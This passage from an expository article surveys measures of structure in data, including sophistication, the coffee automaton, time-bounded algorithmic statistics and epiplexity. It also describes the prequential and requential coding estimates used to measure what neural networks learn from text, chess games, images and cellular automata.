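A more damaging objection is that an observer with unlimited time finds a simple origin for nearly everything. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, show that any short program that uses coin tosses, such as a simulation of two fluids mixing, almost always produces an unsophisticated output. For an output x, the set of all outputs about as probable as x is a good model, and specifying it takes only the program and about log n bits. *Information is sophistication*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, gives the example of a record of when the Sun reaches a certain point in the sky each day. Simple equations and small measurement errors account for the record, however intricate it looks. An observer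 with unlimited time would also treat encrypted English the same as plain English.

Defenders can reply that this is the right answer for an unlimited observer, but the strings that do score highly are not rich in structure in any ordinary sense. According to Antunes and colleagues, the small models that sophistication picks out can be computed from the number of halting programs of a given length, so they mostly contain information about the halting problem. Critics they cite doubt that such a model is a cleaned-up version of x. Requiring that a short program that halts on every input be able to compute the model from x avoids this problem. The resulting measure can be much larger than ordinary sophistication.

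Aaronson and colleagues object to depth on different grounds, because rich patterns do not need long computations. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, quickly produces intricate patterns from a short program. Aaronson and colleagues recommend versions of sophistication that limit the programs' running time, because these measures can take large values for physical systems and are the only versions anyone could hope to compute.

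### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea on a model of cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits above the coffee, and again at the end, when the two are fully mixed. In between, tendrils and swirls make it harder to describe. Entropy only rises during mixing, so they needed a different measure, one that rises and then falls.

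"Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems: The Coffee Automaton" models a cup of coffee as an n × n grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step swaps one pair of neighboring cells with different contents. In the non-interacting version, each step moves every cream particle one cell in a random direction, and any number of particles may share a cell. The paper estimates entropy by the size of the grid after compression with gzip. To estimate apparent complexity, it replaces each cell by the average of the square block around it, rounds the averages to three levels (coffee, mixed and cream) and measures the compressed size of the result. This amounts to a sophistication in which the only allowed model for an image is the set of all images with the same rounded averages.

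In both versions, the estimated entropy rose, while the apparent complexity rose and then fell. The peak complexity grew in proportion to the side length n, and the time to reach it grew in proportion to n². The maximum entropy grew in proportion to n², the number of cells.

Part of the rise was an artifact. If the blurred cup shades smoothly from cream to coffee, some row lies close to a rounding threshold, and tiny fluctuations in that row make the file longer. Aaronson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with seven levels and moved cells to the most common level in their row if they were one level away from it. The non-interacting version then lost most of its hump, while the interacting version kept its hump with more noise.

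For the non-interacting version, they prove that this is correct. The expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. If the blocks are large enough, the actual amounts stay so close to these expectations that the whole corrected image can be computed from n and t, and its complexity is at most log₂ n + log₂ t plus a constant. With ten shades of gray and n = 100, their condition requires blocks much wider than 54 cells, so the proof applies to cups much larger than the 100 × 100 grids they show.

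Nobody had proved a matching result for the interacting version, where the evidence is compressed file sizes. A larger file may only reflect a pattern that gzip cannot use. The choice of blur is also open to question, though Aaronson and colleagues defend averaging over neighboring cells on the grounds that the particles only affect their neighbors and people see large features more easily than small ones.

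Statistical complexity, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, measures the process that generates the data instead of a single state or string. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of the causal state, or how many bits about the past an ideal predictor has to remember. A fair coin and a constant sequence each have one causal state and a complexity of 0 bits. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two states and a complexity of 1 bit. If a 1 can never follow a 1 but both values are equally likely after a 0, the two states have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the complexity is 0.92 bits. The ideal predictor has unlimited computing power, so for a pseudorandom generator that updates a 128-bit internal state with every output bit, it has to remember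 up to 128 bits. A fast observer can't do noticeably better than treating the output as a fair coin.

### Algorithmic statistics in polynomial time

Milovanov and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Stochasticity in Algorithmic Statistics for Polynomial Time*, put time limits on both the model and the tests that can refute it. Their models are probability distributions that a short, fast program can sample from. Such a distribution is acceptable for x if x passes every short, fast test that nearly all samples pass. Suppose x is a 1,000-bit perfect square. The uniform distribution over all 1,000-bit numbers is not acceptable, because x fails the test "is not a square", which is short and fast and which all but about one in 2⁵⁰⁰ of those numbers pass. The uniform distribution over 1,000-bit squares is acceptable. The test "is not equal to x" does not refute it, because a program for that test usually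 has to contain x and so is not short.

A stricter notion, plausibility, also allows long tests but requires stronger evidence from them. A test of l bits refutes a distribution only if x passes and the probability that a sample passes is well below 2^(−l). A distribution is optimal if it gives x a probability close to 2^(−Kᵗ(x)). Under an assumption about the hardness of certain problems, this is about the highest probability that a simple, fast model can give x.

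Pseudorandom generators show that a distribution can be acceptable for a string without being plausible or optimal. Suppose G stretches 1,000 random bits to 2,000, and x is one of its outputs. Milovanov and Vereshchagin prove that for 99% of seeds, once the seeds are long enough, the uniform distribution over strings of the output's length is acceptable for x, because a short, fast test that refuted it would break the generator. The uniform distribution is not plausible, however, because a program of about 1,000 bits that contains the seed recognizes x, while a uniform sample equals x with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. It is also not optimal, because a program of about 1,000 bits prints x quickly. An observer who has to find a short test therefore accepts x as noise, unless they already have the seed.

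Some strings have no simple, acceptable model, assuming that certain puzzles are hard to solve. The puzzles come in families, with at most one puzzle for each length, and a fast program can check their solutions. The assumption is that for some such family, no fast randomized program can solve every solvable puzzle. Milovanov and Vereshchagin show that, at infinitely many lengths, the puzzle then has solutions, but no short, fast sampler produces one with more than a tiny probability. Let x be a solution at one of these lengths. Any simple distribution proposed as a model for x is unacceptable, because the program that checks solutions is a short, fast test that x passes and nearly all samples fail.

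The unlimited theory also contains strings without simple models, but they require information about the halting problem. A time limit rules out models that no fast program can sample from, and an ordinary search problem is then enough to produce strings without simple models. The proof needs an assumption because nobody has ruled out that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory is also solvable in polynomial time (P = PSPACE), in which case every string would have a simple, acceptable model. The theorem excludes only models of up to c·log n bits, for any constant c. Milovanov and Vereshchagin leave open whether some strings need a model whose length is a fixed fraction of their own.

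### Four strings that all look like noise

These measures differ most clearly from what a fast observer can find when the observer cannot tell a string from coin tosses. All strings in the table have 10,000 bits, and the figures omit constants and logarithmic terms. Computational depth uses a polynomial time limit.

| String | K(x) | Sophistication | Computational depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
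| Output of a generator with a 128-bit seed | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| First string that no shorter program prints in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| The sophisticated string | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

Sophistication matches the fast observer's model size for the first three strings but not for the fourth, whose 3,000-bit model that observer could never run. It counts 128 bits of noise in the second string, the generator's output, where a fast observer without the seed needs 10,000. Computational depth shows that a time limit hides something in the last two strings, but it is zero for the generator's output because, like Kᵗ, it leaves out the time needed to find the seed.

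An observer with little computing time needs a long model to predict English text well, while one with unlimited time might replace much of that model with a simpler process that takes far longer to run. A definition that measures the first observer's model must limit the model's running time. To count a pseudorandom generator's output as noise, it must also fix the model before the seed is drawn, as cryptographers do with their tests. Epiplexity meets both requirements by minimizing the average code length over a random variable, using only models that run within the limit.

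## Epiplexity: description length under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and co-authors published their definition of epiplexity in January 2026 and revised it in March. It keeps the two-part code but admits only T-time models, which are programs P that can both draw a sample and compute the probability P(x) of any n-bit string x within T(n) steps. Let |P| be the length of the program in bits and X the data, regarded as a random variable. Then

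P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] among all programs that meet the limit T,

S_T(X) = |P*|, and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity and H_T the time-bounded entropy. The expected value is the average log loss, or the number of bits that an ideal code based on P needs for the data. If several programs tie, the shortest one counts. (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also uses the word "epiplexity" for a mutual information between an agent's state and its environment, which is a different quantity.)

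Suppose X is 10,000 fair coin tosses. A program that returns the probability 2^(−10,000) for every string has a small fixed length c and a loss of 10,000 bits. No model can have an expected loss below the Shannon entropy, which is also 10,000 bits, so a longer program cannot lower the expected loss. The epiplexity is therefore at most c, and the time-bounded entropy is 10,000 bits up to a constant.

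Now suppose X is 0101… or 1010…, each with probability ½. A short program can check whether the bits alternate and return ½ if they do and 0 if they don't. It runs in time proportional to the string's length n, and its loss is 1 bit. Both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy stay constant as n grows.

The sum S_T + H_T is at least the Shannon entropy. It is at most n plus a constant, because the model for coin tosses is always available. A larger budget only adds programs to choose from, so the sum can't rise with T, though either part alone can.

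### A generator's output as noise

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random k-bit seed to n bits, and let ε(k) be the largest advantage that any fast test has against it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for every polynomial time limit,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(seed)) ≤ n + c, and S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε(k).

The proof turns any good model into a test. Given a fast model P, let the test output 1 on x if P(x) is at least 2^(−(n−t)), meaning that P saves at least t bits on x. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings pass, a fraction 2^(−t) of all n-bit strings. The generator's outputs pass with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε(k), since otherwise the test would break the generator. Adding these probabilities for t = 1 to n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε(k) bits on average, and rounding adds at most one more bit to this bound. Almost all of the n bits therefore remain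 as loss. The two parts sum to at most n + c, so only a constant is left for the program.

With n = 10,000 and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the term nε is about a hundred-millionth of a bit. The theorem requires a generator that is secure even against tests with built-in advice, because P can be thousands of bits long and contain any information.

### Who has to be fast

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ, is at most 128 bits plus a constant for every output of a generator with a 128-bit seed. It differs from epiplexity by almost 10,000 bits, even though both measures limit time.

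Suppose a sender has to transmit x to a receiver. Kᵗ requires only the receiver to be fast. The sender can try all 2¹²⁸ seeds to find the right one, then send it with the program for G. The receiver runs G once. Under time-bounded entropy, the code for x has length log₂ 1/P(x), so the sender has to compute P(x) within the time limit without knowing the seed.

| Measure | Fast sender required? | Fast receiver required? | Bits for 10,000 bits from a random 128-bit seed |
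|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | no | no | at most 128 |
| Kᵗ | no | yes | at most 128, plus a constant |
| Time-bounded entropy | yes | yes | about 10,000 |

The program "pick a random seed and run G" samples the outputs quickly and with exactly the right distribution. But the probability it gives to x is the number of seeds that produce x, divided by 2¹²⁸, and computing this would reveal whether any seed produces x. If the definition required only fast sampling, this program would qualify, and the time-bounded entropy would fall to 128 bits.

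The same requirement prevents a collapse that Finzi and colleagues found in a simpler proposal, which replaces K with Kᵗ in the definition of sophistication. Under that proposal, every string has a model of the same constant size. The model is a program that treats its input as another program, runs it for t steps and prints the result, or 0 if there is none yet. It counts as a model because it halts on every input, and its input can be the shortest fast program for any string. Given coin tosses as input, it would also be a fast sampler. But if one-way functions exist, it could not compute its own probabilities quickly, since that would again expose the generator. Epiplexity would therefore exclude it.

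The definition also averages over seeds. If the seed were fixed, a program could include it and have no loss, and the two parts would total at most 128 bits plus a constant. Epiplexity is a property of a source, and the same string can be noise from one source and fully predictable from another.

### What computation adds, and why order matters

A seed of k coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about k bits, and the generator expands it into an n-bit string whose time-bounded entropy is about n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the increase is more than n − k − nε(k) − c. For a 128-bit seed and 10,000 bits of output, a deterministic program adds about 9,870 bits of time-bounded entropy without increasing Shannon entropy.

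A map that is easy to undo can't raise the sum S_T + H_T by much. If the map and its inverse both have short, fast programs, a model of the input can be turned into a model of the output. The new model finds the probability of an output by undoing the map and looking up the probability of the input. The sum then rises by at most about the length of those programs, provided the budget leaves time to run them. Finzi and colleagues conclude that people who make synthetic data should use transformations without a simple, fast inverse. In the theorem, though, the generator adds only noise.

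The order of prediction is irrelevant to Shannon entropy, because H(X) + H(Y|X) and H(Y) + H(X|Y) both equal the entropy of the pair. This chain rule fails for a fast observer. Let f be a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Let X be uniformly random and Y = f(X). Then for every constant c, once n is large enough,

H_T(Y) + H_T(X|Y) > H_T(X) + H_T(Y|X) + c log₂ n

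for polynomial time limits. The conditional terms use models that receive one variable as input and predict the other.

X and Y are both uniformly random, so H_T(X) and H_T(Y) are each n bits, up to constants. H_T(Y|X) is a constant, because a short program can compute f(x). To bound H_T(X|Y), let φ(y) be the probability that the best model assigns to the correct x when given y. Drawing one sample from the model inverts f with probability φ(y). Because f is hard to invert, the average of φ must be negligible. H_T(X|Y) is the model's average loss, log₂ 1/φ(y), which is at least log₂ of 1 divided by the average φ. If no fast algorithm inverts f with a probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, the loss is at least 40 bits. For an unlimited observer it would be zero.

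A product of two large primes shows the same asymmetry, if factoring is as hard as it seems. An observer who has seen the primes can easily predict the product. The product also fully determines the primes, but a fast observer who has seen only the product can't compute them. Finzi and colleagues also show that a model that predicts in both orders must violate Bayes' theorem if it fits the easy direction well. For some pair, the joint probability it computes in one order exceeds the one it computes in the other by a factor that eventually outgrows any fixed power of n.

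This theorem applies to an observer who has to predict y before seeing x. A model of the whole pair can read both strings, check that y = f(x) and return 2^(−n), whichever string comes first. The sum S_T + H_T for the pair is therefore n plus a constant in both orders, and the same holds for any rearrangement that is easy to carry out and undo. In the chess experiment of Finzi and colleagues, the same games written in two orders gave different values because the networks had to predict from left to right.

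### How much structure has a proof

Finzi and colleagues prove that, if there are one-way functions that resist programs with built-in advice, the epiplexity of some random variables on n-bit strings grows at least in proportion to log n. They use a function F_K with an m-bit key K. When K is random, no fast program can distinguish the function's values from random ones. For a fixed key, X is a random m-bit string x followed by F_K(x), which is a little over 4m bits long.

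A model that contains the key takes about 2m bits in total, m for the key and m for x. A model that treats everything as noise takes more than 5m. Including the key therefore shortens the total description, but a shorter program might do equally well. Finzi and colleagues use a counting argument to rule out programs of up to log₂ m bits. A fixed program that modeled X well for many different keys would distinguish F_K from a random function, so each program can work for only a negligible fraction of keys. There are fewer than 2m programs of up to log₂ m bits, and together they still work for only a negligible fraction. For some key, therefore, none of these programs models X well, and the best model must be longer than log₂ m bits.

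For a key of a million bits, this guarantees an epiplexity above 20 bits, but the true value could be anywhere up to about a million. The bound is low because a negligible advantage only has to shrink faster than every polynomial. If every fast test's advantage shrank exponentially with m, the same count would give a bound proportional to m. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than what they estimate for natural data. The argument also doesn't identify the key.

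The structure in this proof is a secret key that no fast observer could find. Like usable information, epiplexity is defined by the best allowed program, however hard that program is to find. Finzi and colleagues say their measure improves on usable information by setting a single limit on training and running time. Their estimates do include the time for a training run, but the formal definition doesn't count the time spent searching for the program.

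*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, depends on this distinction. It describes a risk model that learns from a simulator of financial crises, and points out that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's source code. The drop may well be large for a real learner. But under the formal definition, P* could have contained the code all along, so providing d bits of code lowers S_T + H_T by at most about d bits.

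### Patterns in place of a long calculation

A smaller budget can also increase epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues explain this with Conway's Game of Life. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

Suppose an observer sees a board of 2,000 × 2,000 cells and has to predict it 4,000 steps later. With enough time, the observer can run a program of a few lines that applies the rule 4,000 times. This program makes no errors, but it performs 16 billion cell updates. An observer with less time needs shortcuts. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells away unless it hits something. Other patterns include static blocks, oscillators and guns that fire gliders. A program that lists these patterns, their speeds and the results of their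 collisions can predict much of the board quickly, but it is far longer than the rule.

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to define emergence. They compare two observers of a system that repeats a simple rule, one with a much larger time limit than the other. The system is emergent if the observers' epiplexities differ by at most a constant for one step, but differ for many steps by an amount that grows without bound as the system gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life qualifies, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns. Their evidence is an experiment with a simpler cellular automaton.

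As the budget grows, epiplexity in such a system first rises and then drops. An observer with very little time can't use the list of patterns, so it uses a short, poor model. With more time, longer lists become useful, until there is enough time to simulate the system and a few lines of code replace the list. Similarly, in chess, a short program that searches every continuation plays perfectly but takes exponential time, while the networks of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, have tens of millions of parameters.

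*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of all theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can list them by trying every string. A learner with limited time probably needs a longer program that stores the most common arguments. For natural data, the short, slow program might be a simulation of physics. Finzi and colleagues consider such a simulation out of reach for any physical observer, and expect that more computing power will reveal more structure in practice.

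They also conjecture that the best model of some data can be longer than the program that generated the data, by more than any constant. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, while a reader predicting the name has to reason from the clues to the culprit. Generating the text is easy but computing its probabilities is hard, as with the generator, although a clever reader can solve the mystery.

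*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), by Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, is a follow-up that shares authors with the original paper. They write that the original established that computation can create epiplexity, that epiplexity depends on the order of the data, and that it can exceed the information in the generating process. This overstates the theory. The theorems prove that computation can increase time-bounded entropy and that data order affects it, but the support for epiplexity comes from experiments and the conjecture.

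### Dataset size, machine and content

Epiplexity depends on how much data the program has to describe. Suppose a spelling table takes 100,000 bits and saves 0.01 bits per letter. P* would include the table only if the text were longer than ten million letters, because only then would it save more bits than it takes up. Finzi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing, epiplexity never falls as more data of the same kind arrive, and the entropy per token never rises. A figure for the epiplexity of English should therefore be given with the number of words it applies to.

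The choice of machine or programming language affects S_T + H_T by at most a constant, if one allows for the difference in speed, but it can affect epiplexity much more. Suppose one program has 1,000 bits and a loss of 9,000, and another has 3,000 bits and a loss of 7,001. The first has the smaller total by one bit, so the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. In a language that makes the second program two bits shorter and leaves the first unchanged, the second has the smaller total, and the epiplexity of the same data is 2,998 bits.

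Near-ties of this kind arise naturally, for example with a million tosses of a coin whose bias has no pattern in its digits. One program contains the bias to about ten binary digits, since further digits would lengthen the program by more than they reduced the loss. Another program starts without the bias and estimates it from the tosses it has already read. Its poor early predictions add about ten bits of loss, so the two totals are almost equal, and a difference of a few bits determines whether the bias counts as structure or as noise.

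The same trick works on a larger scale. A program could start with an untrained neural network, predict each word of a dataset and then train the network on that word. If the time limit allows for the training, this program is a valid model of the dataset, and its length doesn't include the trained weights. If no other model gave a shorter total description, the epiplexity of a trillion words would be the length of a training script. Finzi and colleagues avoid this in their estimates by fixing the trained network before it encodes the data. A time limit also restricts the trick, because no fast program can learn a well-hidden key as it reads, so the key has to be in the program from the start, as it is in the existence proof.

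The definition does not connect the length of P* to any particular task. Finzi and colleagues caution that a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to what one wants to do. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a version of this for an approximation of epiplexity used to train image networks. The approximation predicts a network's representation of an image from fixed random features, then computes a score from the singular values of the fitted weights. The paper constructs two representations with identical scores. A linear classifier can label every input correctly from one of them, but does no better than chance from the other.

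## Measuring structure by how a neural network learns

Nobody can search through every program that meets a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. A network's file size is a poor measure of what it has learned, because a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to store even if it has trained on only one sentence. Finzi and colleagues therefore encode the training process instead of the weights.

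### The area above the final loss

Prequential coding goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid (1984). A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and training program.

1. The sender encodes the next batch of data with the current network. If the network gives the batch a probability p, this takes log₂ 1/p bits.
2. The receiver decodes the batch with an identical copy of the network.
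3. Both train their copies on the batch in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They go back to step 1 until there are no more data.

At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The message's total length is the sum of the network's losses on each batch, measured before it trained on that batch.

In an invented example, the data are five batches of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 1,024. An untrained network needs 10 bits to encode each token.

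| Batch | Loss before training on it, bits per token | Loss of the final network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 30.7 | 20 | 10.7 |

The message has 30,700 bits. If the sender and receiver already had the final network, they would need only 20,000 bits for the same data. The 10,700-bit difference is an estimate of what the network absorbed. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and a flat line at the final loss. For pure noise, the loss would stay at 10 bits and the area would be zero.

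For a single token repeated 5,000 times, the loss might fall from 10 bits per token to 0 after the first batch of 1,000 tokens, which still gives 10,000 bits. This is an artifact of the large batches, because the network can't learn anything until it has processed the first one. If one update were still enough, batches of ten tokens would give 100 bits.

The estimate isn't a strict bound. It relies on the rule that the network's complexity equals the complexity of the data and network together minus that of the data given the network. The two measured lengths are upper bounds on those complexities, so their difference can be too high or too low. Suppose the true complexities in the example were 30,000 bits for the data and network together and 15,000 for the data given the network, because the data contain a pattern the network missed. The network's complexity would then be 15,000 bits, well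 above the estimate. The rule also doesn't account for running time, and it fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, add that the subtraction doesn't correspond to any code a receiver could decode.

### A teacher and a student

Most of the bits in a prequential code record which particular data the network saw. Requential coding avoids these bits by encoding a student network trained on synthetic data that a teacher network selects. The receiver never needs the teacher, which is usually a network trained on the real data.

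At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using a pseudorandom generator whose seed the sender and receiver both know. The teacher accepts one using a rule that gives the accepted batch the same distribution as one generated by the teacher. The sender transmits only that batch's number. The receiver regenerates the batch, and both sides train the student on it.

If Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to a batch x, the number takes about

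KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x))

bits. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose a batch is 10,000 coin tosses, the student believes the coin is fair, and the teacher knows that it lands heads nine times in ten. Encoding one particular run of tosses with the student's probabilities takes 10,000 bits. The divergence is only about 5,310 bits, and by the bound that Qiu and colleagues prove, the average message is at most about 30 bits longer than that. The other 4,690 bits are the entropy of the biased coin, and they would only specify which run occurred. When teacher and student agree completely, a few bits are enough for a batch of any size.

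The sum of the divergences over all steps is the requential code length. Unlike the prequential difference, it is the length of an explicit description of the student with a known decoding time, about 6ND operations for a network with N weights trained on D tokens. Finzi and colleagues show that the prequential estimate approximates requential coding with a teacher that is fully trained from the start. With such a teacher, the bits added at every step reflect the student's whole distance from the final network. Following a teacher that stays only slightly ahead of the student takes fewer bits, and prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones.

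The requential code gives an upper bound on the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Even the requential length is not an upper bound on epiplexity alone, because a network that isn't the best model may have a shorter description than the best one. To get close to the minimum sum, Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and look for the shortest total code length at each computing budget. The budget includes training, because a receiver has to replay it.

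Sending a student this way can be prohibitively slow, since one common method draws about 2^KL candidates per batch. Measuring the length is much easier, because you can draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. According to Finzi and colleagues, this is 2 to 10 times slower than the ordinary training that the prequential estimate needs, and they recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings. Qiu and colleagues count about 2.33 times as many arithmetic operations as in ordinary training, with one unit to train the student, one to train the teacher and a third of a unit to sample from the teacher.

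For large language models with a standard balance of size and data, Qiu and colleagues report a code of about 1 bit per weight, while the best methods that round the weights directly need up to 4 bits. At equal loss, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones, despite having more weights.

### Earlier uses of the same sum

Physicists defined a similar area, called excess entropy, in the 1980s. For a stationary process, it is the amount by which estimates of the entropy rate from short blocks exceed the true rate, summed over block lengths. The definition is for an observer with unlimited computing power.

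In 2020, three groups applied sums of this kind to machine learning. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used description length to evaluate probes of language models. In one of their two methods, called prequential, the probe repeatedly trains on a growing part of the labeled data and encodes the next part. If the probed property is easy to learn from a representation, the code is short. They found these code lengths more informative and more stable than the probes' accuracy.

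Whitney and co-authors proposed surplus description length, which Finzi and colleagues describe as the summed loss during training minus either the entropy of the data or a fixed target loss. With a target of 4 bits per token, the invented run has a surplus of 10,700 bits, the same as its prequential estimate. Whitney and co-authors were comparing pretrained representations for a given task, so they preferred a small surplus, which means little remained to be learned. Someone choosing training data would instead look for a large surplus.

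Zhang and co-authors came closest to this second use. They measure how much a classifier has learned from a dataset by summing a difference in losses on held-out data, which they call information transfer. Finzi and colleagues took the subtraction in the prequential estimate partly from them and added the limit on computing time and the search for the best two-part code. Donoway and colleagues apply the same subtraction to labels in their excess description length.

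### Cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues first tried their estimates on data from elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules. The networks received random starting rows of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset had 100 million tokens.

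- Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbor. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and on a row that closes into a ring, the starting row has simply moved 48 places. The loss fell quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produces a chaotic pattern. The networks made no progress, so the time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity near zero.
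- Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide. The loss kept falling slowly with more computing, which gave a high epiplexity and a medium entropy.

These results describe the networks more than the rules. A program that applies rule 30 directly needs 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row and makes no errors. A network with a million weights uses about two million operations to process a single token. So under the formal definition, a budget large enough for such a network also allows a program of a few lines that models each of the three datasets with almost no remaining entropy. The networks learned such a solution only for rule 15.

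Networks could learn rule 30 when it was applied for fewer steps. In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied the rule for eight steps to rows of different lengths. The network's loss reached the Shannon entropy when it saw the starting row first, but stayed above it when the network saw the result first and had to predict the starting row. They also wrote a program for the forward direction in RASP-L, a language for computations that transformers can carry out. Rule 30 is only conjectured to be one-way, and the experiment shows that these networks failed to invert it, but not that every fast program would fail.

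In a third experiment, networks had to predict the result of four steps on 32 cells with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. They reached the best possible loss, h bits, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as if they were trying all 2ʰ completions and discarding those that contradicted the output seen so far. When h was small enough for the networks to manage, hiding cells raised the measured epiplexity.

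The last group of sequences came from random processes with eight symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The network received the transition probabilities for all but h of the symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. With h = 0 it only had to look up probabilities, and with h = 8 it only had to estimate them from the sequence. The estimated epiplexity was highest for values of h in between, where the network had to do both. The program that generated the sequences never estimates anything, so the networks learned a method that the program doesn't contain. Cases of this kind are behind Finzi and colleagues' conjecture that a model can be longer than the program that generated the data.

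### Chess, text and images

The chess experiment used games from Lichess, an online chess site. One version of the dataset gave each game's moves and then the final position, and the other gave the position first. Working out the position from the moves is mechanical, but a network that sees only the position has to infer which moves could have led to it. The version with the position first had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where there was no gap.

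Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of network on two new tasks. The two kinds did equally well on chess puzzles, which ask for the best next move. The networks that had trained with the position first were clearly more accurate at judging how large an advantage one side has. So the position-first data prepared networks better for one of the two tasks, even though the networks had a higher loss on it.

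Finzi and colleagues measured the epiplexity of natural data using requential coding, with networks of up to 160 million weights and at most 5 billion training tokens. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. CIFAR-5M, a set of small images, had the most total information but the lowest epiplexity, because over 99% of its information was random detail in the pixels. Even in text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

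They also extrapolated to a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations, about the training budget of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They used published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and amount of training data. Text again had the most epiplexity and images the least. A preprocessing step that turns patches of an image into tokens from a learned vocabulary raised the value for images significantly. Video had less epiplexity than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat each other.

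### From a measurement to a way of choosing data

If networks reuse what they learn, data with more epiplexity should prepare them better for unfamiliar tasks. Su and colleagues tested this on the five largest domains of the Pile, a collection of training text. For each domain, they trained a network with 124 million weights on 15 billion tokens and tested it on seven tasks without further training. The estimated epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy (p = 0.05). By comparison, the size of the trained weights had a correlation of 0.01. With only five data points, though, the usual 95% interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0 to 0.99.

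Their method EpiSelect uses the estimate during training. For each domain, it repeatedly fits a curve that predicts the loss from the number of tokens seen, including tokens from other domains, and calculates how much the prequential area would grow with more tokens from that domain. It then samples more from the domains with the largest predicted growth.

| Network size | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
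|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The figures are average accuracies on ten tasks after training on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain text from 30 sources. ADO is an earlier method that favors domains whose loss is falling fast. The small networks' scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between training runs, so only the larger network gives real evidence that EpiSelect beats ADO. There, EpiSelect leads by half a point, and scores varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

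Finzi and colleagues had found that ADO picks data with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling, and had linked this to its better results on the Pile. Su and colleagues weaken that evidence. General web text makes up 41% of the version of the Pile they used, and a network trained only on that text did better than one trained on data ADO had chosen. Each method's results could be predicted from how it drew on that domain.

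Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for producing data with high epiplexity, measured as the drop in a second network's loss on everything generated so far. Rewarding predictable text instead made the generator repeat itself, and rewarding only what the second network learned from the current batch made the samples drift toward noise. With the epiplexity reward, the second network's average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an untrained generator raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from the reward.

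### Code length and the shape of the loss

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to calculate the length of a two-part code. The sender specifies a region of weight space in which all settings predict about equally well. Specifying a region that fills a fraction v of the space takes log₂ 1/v bits, so models whose weights need the least precision get the shortest descriptions.

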